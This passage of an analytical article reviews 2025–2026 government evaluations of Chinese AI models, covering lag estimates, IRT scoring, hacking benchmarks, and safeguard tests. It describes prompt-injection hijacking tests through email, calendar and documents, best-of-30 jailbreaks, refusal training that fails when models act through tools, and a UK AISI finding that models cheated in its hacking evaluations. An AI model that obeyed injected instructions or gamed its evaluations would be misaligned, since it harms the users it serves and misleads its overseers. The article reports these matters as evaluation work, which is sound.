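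CAISI's scores can't settle the matter either. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but NIST warned in its report that the political scores were not comparable with those in the September report because the test had changed. To show that a developer has fixed a fault, a tester has to run the same test on the old and new versions.

### Taiwan inspects the apps

In mid-November 2025 Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, published the results of an inspection of five Chinese chatbot apps: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. It carried out the inspection with the Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau and the police's Criminal Investigation Bureau. The inspectors scored each app on 15 indicators from a Taiwanese security standard for mobile software, covering personal data collection, excessive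 permissions, data sharing, extraction of system information and access to biometric data. Tongyi violated 11 of the 15 indicators, Doubao and Yuanbao ten each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight.

The bureau also reported that the chatbots took Beijing's side on Taiwan's status, avoided words such as "democracy" and "Tiananmen", and could in some circumstances produce code for breaking into computers. It gave examples instead of rates, so readers cannot compare these findings with CAISI's 5% and 12%.

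The inspection filled the largest gap in CAISI's report by testing the product that most ordinary people use. But it lacked the comparisons and security tests that CAISI had included. The bureau published no scores for an American or Taiwanese app, so a reader can't tell whether eight violations out of 15 is unusual for a chatbot. It did not test whether attackers could hijack an agent or how often jailbreaks worked, and it did not run any downloaded weights. A Taiwanese company running Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers would learn almost nothing from Tongyi's 11 violations, because those were faults in the app. The bureau advised the public not to download the five apps. That is sensible advice about data collection, but it doesn't settle whether the company should use the model.

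## December 2025 to May 2026: Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and a lag counted in months

CAISI next published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters from a different company, Moonshot. Moonshot released the model on November 6, 2025, and NIST published CAISI's results on December 12 as a short web page.

NIST described K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on the eleven-week-old DeepSeek V3.1. Across the eight benchmarks that CAISI gave both models, the average gain was 4.3 percentage points, mostly from hacking and mathematics. K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of the CVE-Bench tasks, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, although the two tied at 40% on Cybench. It also gained about seven points on each of two maths contests, OTIS-AIME and SMT. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain there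 amounts to two problems. On SMT, K2 Thinking scored 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%, which NIST did not mention in its key findings.

CAISI gave K2 Thinking an enlarged version of its political test, in Spanish and Arabic as well as English and Chinese. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in the other two languages. The Chinese figure is about the same as R1-0528's. The low download count suggests that few people were using K2 Thinking when NIST published the evaluation.

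NIST reported no hijacking or jailbreak tests of K2 Thinking and gave no reason, although Moonshot had promoted the model mainly as an agent. CAISI kept the political test, so someone deciding in December 2025 whether to give K2 Thinking access to a mailbox could learn from CAISI how the model answered questions about Taiwan, but not whether a hostile email could take it over.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

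DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026 under the same permissive licence as R1. NIST published CAISI's evaluation about a week later, on May 1, soon enough to reach people who were still choosing a model, whereas the V3.1 results had come out one day after DeepSeek replaced V3.1. But CAISI tested even less than it had with K2 Thinking. It measured ability and cost, and NIST reported no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or political answers. By July, CAISI had included V4 in security tests as a comparison for another company's model.

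NIST's main finding was a new kind of estimate, which put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5 from August 2025. The estimate is based on nine benchmarks in five domains, with results given here as percentages of tasks solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
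| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Estimated score in points | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

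CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, and the model must work out each puzzle's rule from a few examples.

### From right and wrong answers to a points scale

The last row comes from Item Response Theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from a table of right and wrong answers. Examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. If one class takes an easy exam and another takes a hard one, their percentages are not comparable, but a few students who took both are enough to put everyone on one scale. CAISI has the same problem, because nobody ran PortBench on the models of 2024. NIST's *New Report* introduced the center's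 general case for statistical models of this kind in February 2026.

CAISI uses the simplest version. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the question is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers, which here come from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks are older tests that allow the early models to be compared with the recent ones.

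SWE-bench Verified has 489 problems and OTIS-AIME has 30, so an unweighted fit would mostly measure how well a model fixes bugs. CAISI therefore gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It sets the odds at e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ, so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every question, easy or hard. CAISI converts ability into points, as chess ratings do, so that a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every model's ability and every question's difficulty would not change any prediction.

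V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same week, scored 1260. The difference is 460 points, and 10 to the power 460/400 is about 14, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds on any task. What that means in practice depends on the task:

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The advantage almost disappears on easy tasks, so the three maths contests, where every model scored at least 90%, are a poor measure of the gap.

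None of the raw scores show a factor of 14. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 4.5 times V4 Pro's. Some of the difference is expected, because a benchmark includes tasks that both models always solve and tasks that neither can, and those pull the two averages together. But on SWE-bench Verified the factor is only 1.5, and one gap in ability could explain both results only if the mixture of tasks were very odd. The simple version of IRT gives each model a single ability for all tasks, so a model that is excellent at maths and mediocre at hacking gets a number somewhere between the two, which may describe neither.

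### How the lag comes off the trend line

Once every model has a score, CAISI plots the scores against release dates. It gave its fullest account of the next steps in July, in an appendix to its CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which used nearly the same method:

1. Keep only frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country.
2. Start with OpenAI's o1, the point at which frontier models began to reason at length before answering.
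3. Fit a straight line through the American models and another through the Chinese ones, by least squares.

The lag is the number of months between the date when the American line reached the Chinese model's score and the Chinese model's release. For V4 Pro, comparing just two models gives nearly the same answer, because GPT-5, which NIST judged to perform similarly, came out eight and a half months earlier.

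If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose about 460 points in those eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month. NIST gave V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way, or about half a month of progress at that rate. Luck on individual questions therefore hardly affects the estimated lag, and an error of several months would have to come from the choice of tests, their weights or the way the lag was counted.

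The frontier also rose unevenly. On the same assumption, it gained about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, then about 260 in the eleven weeks to GPT-5.5, a change of pace that a straight line hides. When the leader speeds up, a follower that stays eight months behind falls further behind in points, so the gap can widen in points while holding steady in months. This explains how two people can look at one chart and disagree about whether China is falling behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took CAISI's chart to show a widening gap and objected that the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady one. NIST itself wrote only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months.

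### Why DeepSeek's own tests looked better

NIST read DeepSeek's technical report as showing that V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's tests, it matched a model from the previous summer. NIST pointed to CAISI's use of non-public benchmarks as a reason for the difference. The largest gaps between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges, and DeepSeek had not reported results for any of them.

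The contrast is smaller than NIST made it look, because DeepSeek had not claimed to be two months behind. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* quoted DeepSeek's estimate that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", an unusual admission at a launch. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek compared V4's reasoning and agent skills to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both about five months old. NIST did not mention any of this. The dispute was between DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months and NIST's of eight. *DeepSeek V4*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter usually well informed about Chinese laboratories, said the model felt further behind than DeepSeek admitted.

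A developer's results can look better than an outsider's for several reasons. The developer chooses which benchmarks to report, questions from public benchmarks leak into training data (sometimes by accident), and developers deliberately train on similar material. *GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 article in the newsletter Interconnects, described subtle tuning to benchmarks as standard practice at a remarkable number of laboratories, many of which buy data for the tests on which they are behind. A held-out benchmark, whose questions are not public, protects fully against leaks but only partly against deliberate tuning, because a developer can still train on similar tasks.

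V4 Pro's results fit this explanation. It trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 74%, and by 16 points on the private PortBench, where it scored 44%. CAISI found the same pattern in July with GLM-5.2. Its developer placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI measured it as significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

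But in CAISI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored almost exactly the same as V4 Pro, with 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. Either OpenAI tuned its small model to the public test about as much as DeepSeek did, or SWE-bench Verified has become so easy that models of middling and high ability score nearly alike on it, while PortBench still separates them. Probably both are true. In both cases, the drop from one test to the other cannot prove that DeepSeek trained on the answers.

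Still, CAISI did held-out testing better than DeepSeek could have. DeepSeek can't produce a convincing held-out result for its own model because it would control both the test and the model, and few private companies without a model to sell have the budget to build such a test. Unfortunately, CAISI used held-out tests only to measure ability. Testing V4 Pro against a private set of jailbreaks would have given users safety information that DeepSeek had an incentive to leave out.

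### What pre-committing protects against

NIST stated that CAISI had committed to its suite of benchmarks before seeing the results. Without that commitment, a tester could run 20 benchmarks on two equally good models, report the five on which the Chinese one happened to do worst, and publish a gap due entirely to chance. Even an honest tester could do this, because people who expect a gap tend to find reasons to distrust the tests that don't show one.

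Committing to a suite in advance gives only limited protection against bias, because someone who knows that Chinese laboratories are strong in maths and weak in hacking can choose a suite with plenty of hacking. Outsiders also have to trust NIST on the timing, unless CAISI publishes a dated list of benchmarks before testing begins. The commitment covered the whole suite, but NIST illustrated its point with a chart of only the benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged, next to a chart of the ones DeepSeek had chosen. That comparison leaves out the six tests in the table on which V4 Pro came within about seven points of GPT-5.5.

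The suite also changes between evaluations. In July, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 without ARC-AGI-2 or the abstract reasoning domain, which had been one of V4 Pro's worst. CAISI may have had good reasons, but V4 Pro's eight-month lag and GLM-5.2's six-month lag were measured with slightly different sets of tests.

### V4 Pro was usually cheaper

Unlike in September, the cost comparison favored DeepSeek. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met CAISI's rules for a match. V4 Pro cost less than it on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The two models were closely matched, with scores of 800 and 749 that are within their margins of error.

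Part of the reason is how the two companies charge for text that a model rereads. For each million tokens, DeepSeek charged $1.74 for new text, 1.45 cents for text V4 Pro had recently read, and $3.48 for text it wrote. OpenAI charged 75 cents, 7.5 cents and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. An agent rereads its whole history at every step. A job in which it reads 200,000 new tokens, rereads 9.8 million and writes 50,000 costs about 66 cents with V4 Pro and $1.11 with GPT-5.4 mini. If the agent instead reads the 200,000 tokens once and writes a 5,000-token answer, V4 Pro costs about twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini.

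CAISI left out PortBench because its method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. These were the two held-out tests, so the finding covers only benchmarks that developers could have prepared for. NIST again based a claim about "other models of similar capability" on a single comparison, this time in DeepSeek's favor.

### Objections to the eight months

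The Decoder wrote that CAISI probably had its own political agenda. The estimated lag did have political uses. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that put China six to twelve months behind, until Moonshot's Kimi K3 shook their confidence. CAISI's instructions include assessing international competition, so it was bound to produce such an estimate, but its method has some weaknesses unrelated to motive.

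CAISI gave each domain equal weight. That is a reasonable choice, but giving each benchmark equal weight would also be reasonable, and V4 Pro would have looked better under that rule. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on three of the nine benchmarks, and two of those, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, are the only tests in their domains. If CAISI's weights applied to these nine alone, those three benchmarks would carry half the total weight, while the three maths contests, on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, would share a fifth. The true proportions are uncertain because the fit also includes older benchmarks. V4 Pro's hacking score is also an estimate, since CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges and used IRT to fill in the rest.

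NIST described the ARC-AGI-2 questions as held out and uncontaminated, but added that a limited number of third parties may have seen them. *How far behind are open models*, a spring 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, warns that results on this benchmark may overstate the gap between open and closed models. Anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer's servers, so any leak favours the closed side. CAISI ran V4 Pro on machines it rented, so DeepSeek could not see the questions. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on the puzzles, and a leak is unlikely to account for all of a 33-point difference.

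Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard tools for fitting IRT come from human testing, which has many test-takers and relatively few questions. AI benchmarks have few test-takers and many questions, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of a smooth spread. CAISI had 35 models and well over a thousand questions, so it had to estimate each question's difficulty from at most 35 results. If every model solved a question, CAISI could learn only that it was easy. This probably has little effect on the ranking, since each model answered hundreds of questions, but the distances between models are less certain, and the lag depends on them.

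Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, show how much the estimated lag can depend on the counting rule. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in the same week as V4 Pro, scored 151.6 on the group's index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. Counting from GPT-5, the last model K2.6 beat, gives a lag of more than eight months, while counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher, gives five. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes the score of GPT-5.5. CAISI's trend line avoids choosing between two neighbouring models but assumes that progress follows a straight line.

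Independent evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep private questions from the developer, but a badly configured host can make a model look weaker than it is. CAISI handled this well by running the weights itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings and first reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA score.

### Independent estimates of the lag

The other estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, whereas CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. This makes little difference in practice because the leading open-weight models have been Chinese. For the period from July 2024 onwards, the LessWrong analysis gave almost the same results when it counted only Chinese models.

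Its method differs from CAISI's. For each of 17 benchmarks, the analysts set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them the next January, a gap of 4.3 months. The analysts measured benchmarks with public questions and those with private questions separately, and the results were very different.

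Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles item response theory (IRT) but uses each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its individual answers. Two other sources use indexes from the firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart, uses its Intelligence Index, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses its Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. Both compare an open model with the first closed model that did at least as well. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete.

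| Estimate | Models behind | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| DeepSeek's own, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 to 6 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | Best open models, spring 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | Best open models, spring 2026 | 4 to 6 |
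| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, average since January | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open models | 4.4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 |

For V4 Pro, the longest estimate of the lag is almost four times the shortest. The shortest comes from an index that, according to Interconnects, Z.ai wants to score highly on because the result moves its share price. The LessWrong analysts also found that the gap on private tests was almost twice the gap on public ones, so CAISI's eight months looks ordinary for an evaluator that relies heavily on private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar lags on some unfamiliar skills, with about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and six to seven for hacking. Eight months is probably a better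 guide than two to how V4 Pro would do on work its developer had not prepared it for.

By Raschka's estimates, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier Chinese models, Raschka estimates that R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95, so by this measure the lag at release had shortened. If public tests still understate the lag by a factor of nearly two, the lag on private tests in December 2026 would be five or six months, but nobody has measured that.

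All of these estimates measure the lag from publicly released models, and Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The estimates also describe the past. V4 Pro's eight months is the age of the American model it had caught up with, and its successors could need more or fewer months to match GPT-5.5.

For safety, the lag is best read as a warning period in which governments and defenders can prepare. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with extra safeguards on biology, in case it could help a novice make a weapon. If V4 Pro is as capable as GPT-5, people could download a model of that general level, without filters, less than nine months later. But a single score averaged over hacking, coding, science, puzzles and maths can't establish that V4 Pro has GPT-5's skill in biology, and NIST again reported no test of that skill.

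## June and July 2026: hacking skill and safeguards in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai, a Beijing company that had gone public in Hong Kong in January, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. The 21-page report brought back the hijacking and jailbreak tests that CAISI had left out of its previous two evaluations, and added questions on biology. CAISI judged the model's safeguards and security "mixed". The report had no section on political content or cost, two subjects that critics had disputed in 2025. NIST posted the summary without a statement from the commerce secretary.

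For each subject, CAISI listed its own results alongside whatever Z.ai had reported about the model. Z.ai had reported nothing on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards. Its model card included two coding scores, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Z.ai also did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch. Everything the public knew about the model's safety in July therefore came from outsiders.

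### Overall ability and hacking

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. To test the model fairly, CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics contests, without which the model's scores fell by 5% to 10%. It also ran a compressed version of the weights, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers, and checked that this version reproduced two of the company's published scores.

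GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking. CAISI fitted a separate IRT scale to the hacking tests and found the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. In September 2025, DeepSeek had been further behind in hacking than in any other subject. The scores below are percentages. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
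|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) was new to CAISI's evaluations. It collects 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a description of a flaw and the published fix, and has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw, not whether it can find a new one. Exploiting known flaws mainly endangers people who haven't yet installed the fix.

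Lee and Brumley divided each attack into 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. Ordinary software checks each milestone, so no AI judge is needed. CAISI's score is the share of milestones that a model reached across all the flaws. The first five cover only reaching the faulty code and making it misbehave. If all 16 apply to every flaw, a model that reached only those five each time would score 5/16, or about 31%. GLM-5.2's 21.4% would then be an average of between three and four milestones per flaw. It doesn't mean that the model completed a fifth of the attacks.

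When Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models in May, most runs stalled at this early stage. GPT-5.5 was the only public model to gain full control, which it did on one flaw with the help of OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview gained it on 18 of the 41 flaws.

*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, provides an outside check on CAISI's estimate. Irregular also ran the weights itself. It placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable. GLM-5.2 did well on short technical tasks but solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, often completing an early stage and then failing to build on it. CAISI's two hacking benchmarks consist of separate problems, so they would not have shown this weakness as clearly.

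### Filters off, then filters on

CAISI tested the American models in two different configurations, depending on what it was measuring.

| | Ability tests | Hijacking and safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|
| American closed models | System-level safeguards off | System-level safeguards on, as the public gets them |
| Chinese open-weight models | Released weights without a filter | Released weights without a filter |

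All the models kept their trained refusals throughout. CAISI turned off the American developers' filters for the ability tests so that refusals would not lower the scores. It turned them back on for the safeguard tests to see what a member of the public would encounter. It ran the Chinese models on its own rented servers, as a company hosting them for itself would, and warned that results from Z.ai's own service could differ, especially on security and safeguards.

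This design is sensible, and CAISI explained it more clearly than NIST had explained the September 2025 comparisons. But the ability scores overstate how much hacking help the public can get from an American model. The version of Opus 4.8 that scored 38.1% is not the one people get when they sign up. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish running its hacking benchmark on Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Anyone can download the version of GLM-5.2 that scored 21.4%, so it could well be more useful than Opus 4.8 to a criminal without special access, even though it is less skilled at hacking.

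The safeguard results for the American models combine the effects of training and filtering. The open-weight gpt-oss helped separate the two in September 2025, but the four American models that CAISI lists for the July tests (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and GPT-5.5) are all closed. The results therefore show which product refuses more, but not whether Z.ai took less care than Anthropic in training its model to refuse.

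Because CAISI tested no altered weights, its misuse results are a lower bound, as it acknowledged. GLM-5.2 refused no exploit-building tasks, so removing its refusals would help an attacker little with those. But it did refuse some biology questions, and CAISI didn't measure how an altered copy would answer them.

### Hijacking

For the hijacking test, CAISI replaced the public AgentDojo framework with its own private benchmark, HijackEval. The model works as an assistant in a simulated office, with access to email, a calendar and documents. The attacker's instructions reach the model through one of these three sources and try to make it carry out one of four harmful tasks.

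CAISI collected 31 publicly known attacks. For each model and each combination of task and route, it chose the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack on another set. An attack that did well by luck on the first set would lose its advantage on the second. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

A perfect score against public attacks may overstate the strength of GLM-5.2's safeguards, because Z.ai could have trained the model on those attacks. To address this, CAISI ran a second test in which an automated system kept searching for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This test is probably the better guide to what a determined attacker could do, because newly written attacks worked far better than published ones in CAISI's January 2025 experiments.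 However, it provides more limited evidence. CAISI ran the search five times for each model, but on only one harmful task and one route.

CAISI's test provided information that Z.ai had not, and it was useful to companies that have to host their own model and want to build an agent. GLM-5.2 was the safest choice among the open-weight models CAISI tested. The test was also a clear improvement on CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, which had used private benchmarks only to measure ability.

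### Malicious requests and exploit-building tasks

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each clearly stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It gave each model the requests as written, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. AI graders judged whether each answer complied fully, and a separate score measured how many of the relevant details it contained.

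GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with and without a jailbreak. In September 2025, by contrast, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a single well-known jailbreak. The two tests used different questions, but GLM-5.2's was harder because CAISI used the most effective of 30 jailbreaks. That jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. A prompt distorted enough to get past a refusal can also confuse the model.

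CAISI then gave the models ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages, up to a limit of 300, each one completed before the model or its developer's filter stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused.

These results are compatible because the 30 requests stated a criminal purpose and the exploit-building tasks did not. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". The exploit-building tasks are probably closer to real misuse. SaferAI reached a similar result. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

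The weakness also appears outside Z.ai's models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that refusal training for another family of open models held up well in chat but carried over only partially when the models acted through tools. The paper attributes this to shallow recognition of risk, in which a model reacts more to dangerous words than to dangerous purposes, so harmless-sounding phrasing gets past it. It recommends keeping a person in the loop for any consequential action.

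It is debatable whether GLM-5.2 should have refused the exploit-building tasks, since legitimate security testers need the same help. In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an intrusion by OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can, The Next Web reported.

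American companies can get around the dilemma by vetting users, but a developer that publishes its weights can't, so it has to decide how much hacking skill to give the model. CAISI's ability scores can help with that decision, though its test of refusals is of little help.

### Biology

CAISI also tested the models on a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer than the other Chinese models, but far more than the American models, and in more detail. Public jailbreaks often reduced the detail here as well.

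CAISI did not check the answers for accuracy, so the test shows how readily GLM-5.2 discusses dangerous biology but not whether its answers would help anyone do harm.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, came closer to estimating the model's ability. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. If that holds for the biology tasks alone, the combination of near-frontier skill and weak refusals is the most worrying result published about the model.

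### UK AISI's four to seven months

In the same month, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gave the institute's first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability. It put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models. In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

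UK AISI used its own tests. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks a data analyst with little security experience could do to tasks that need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute then repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and a budget 20 times as large, and GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro each matched the same models as before.

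The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test measures whether a model can plan and carry out a long operation. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older, and then stalled. Irregular had found the same weakness on long chains of tasks. UK AISI could not tell whether the models stopped because they lacked the hacking skill for a step or because they could not keep a long plan going.

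The headline range makes DeepSeek look better than the network results do. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best hacking model even when it came out, so on this test V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the best models. UK AISI reasonably treats its network tests as weaker evidence because it has few of them, but they are also the tests most like a real attack.

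UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The true lag would be shorter than the measured one if the closed models cheated more often or more successfully than the open ones, and longer if they cheated less. ExploitBench is better protected because Lee and Brumley designed its checks to resist cheating.

Cost may matter as much as the gap in months. At advertised prices, one full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra attempts help a great deal on tasks where success is partly luck, but not if V4 Pro always stalls at the same step. UK AISI did not buy access to the open models from their developers, so actual costs may have differed.

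Refusals hardly hindered the testing. V4 Pro occasionally refused one of the short tasks, and UK AISI repeated the request a few times until it complied.

The institute interpreted the lag as time for defenders to prepare. It also warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open models would repeat the sharp jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

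Moonshot AI almost immediately launched a model that might repeat that jump. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, became available as an online service on July 16. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, promised to release the full weights by July 27, and left the details of its evaluations to a later technical report.

The two institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after the launch and four days before the weights were due to be released. The tests covered only hacking. Government results for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had come out after anyone could download the models, but Kimi K3's developer could in principle still have acted on the results before releasing the weights.

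| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full control, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Shen (2026) reported the 76% figure in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, a South China Morning Post article, and noted that the institutes did not name the American models. They were probably the newest ones. A month later Z.ai published ExploitBench scores of 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. As in the GLM-5.2 ability tests, the closed models ran with their system-level safeguards off, so the public could not have used them in that form.

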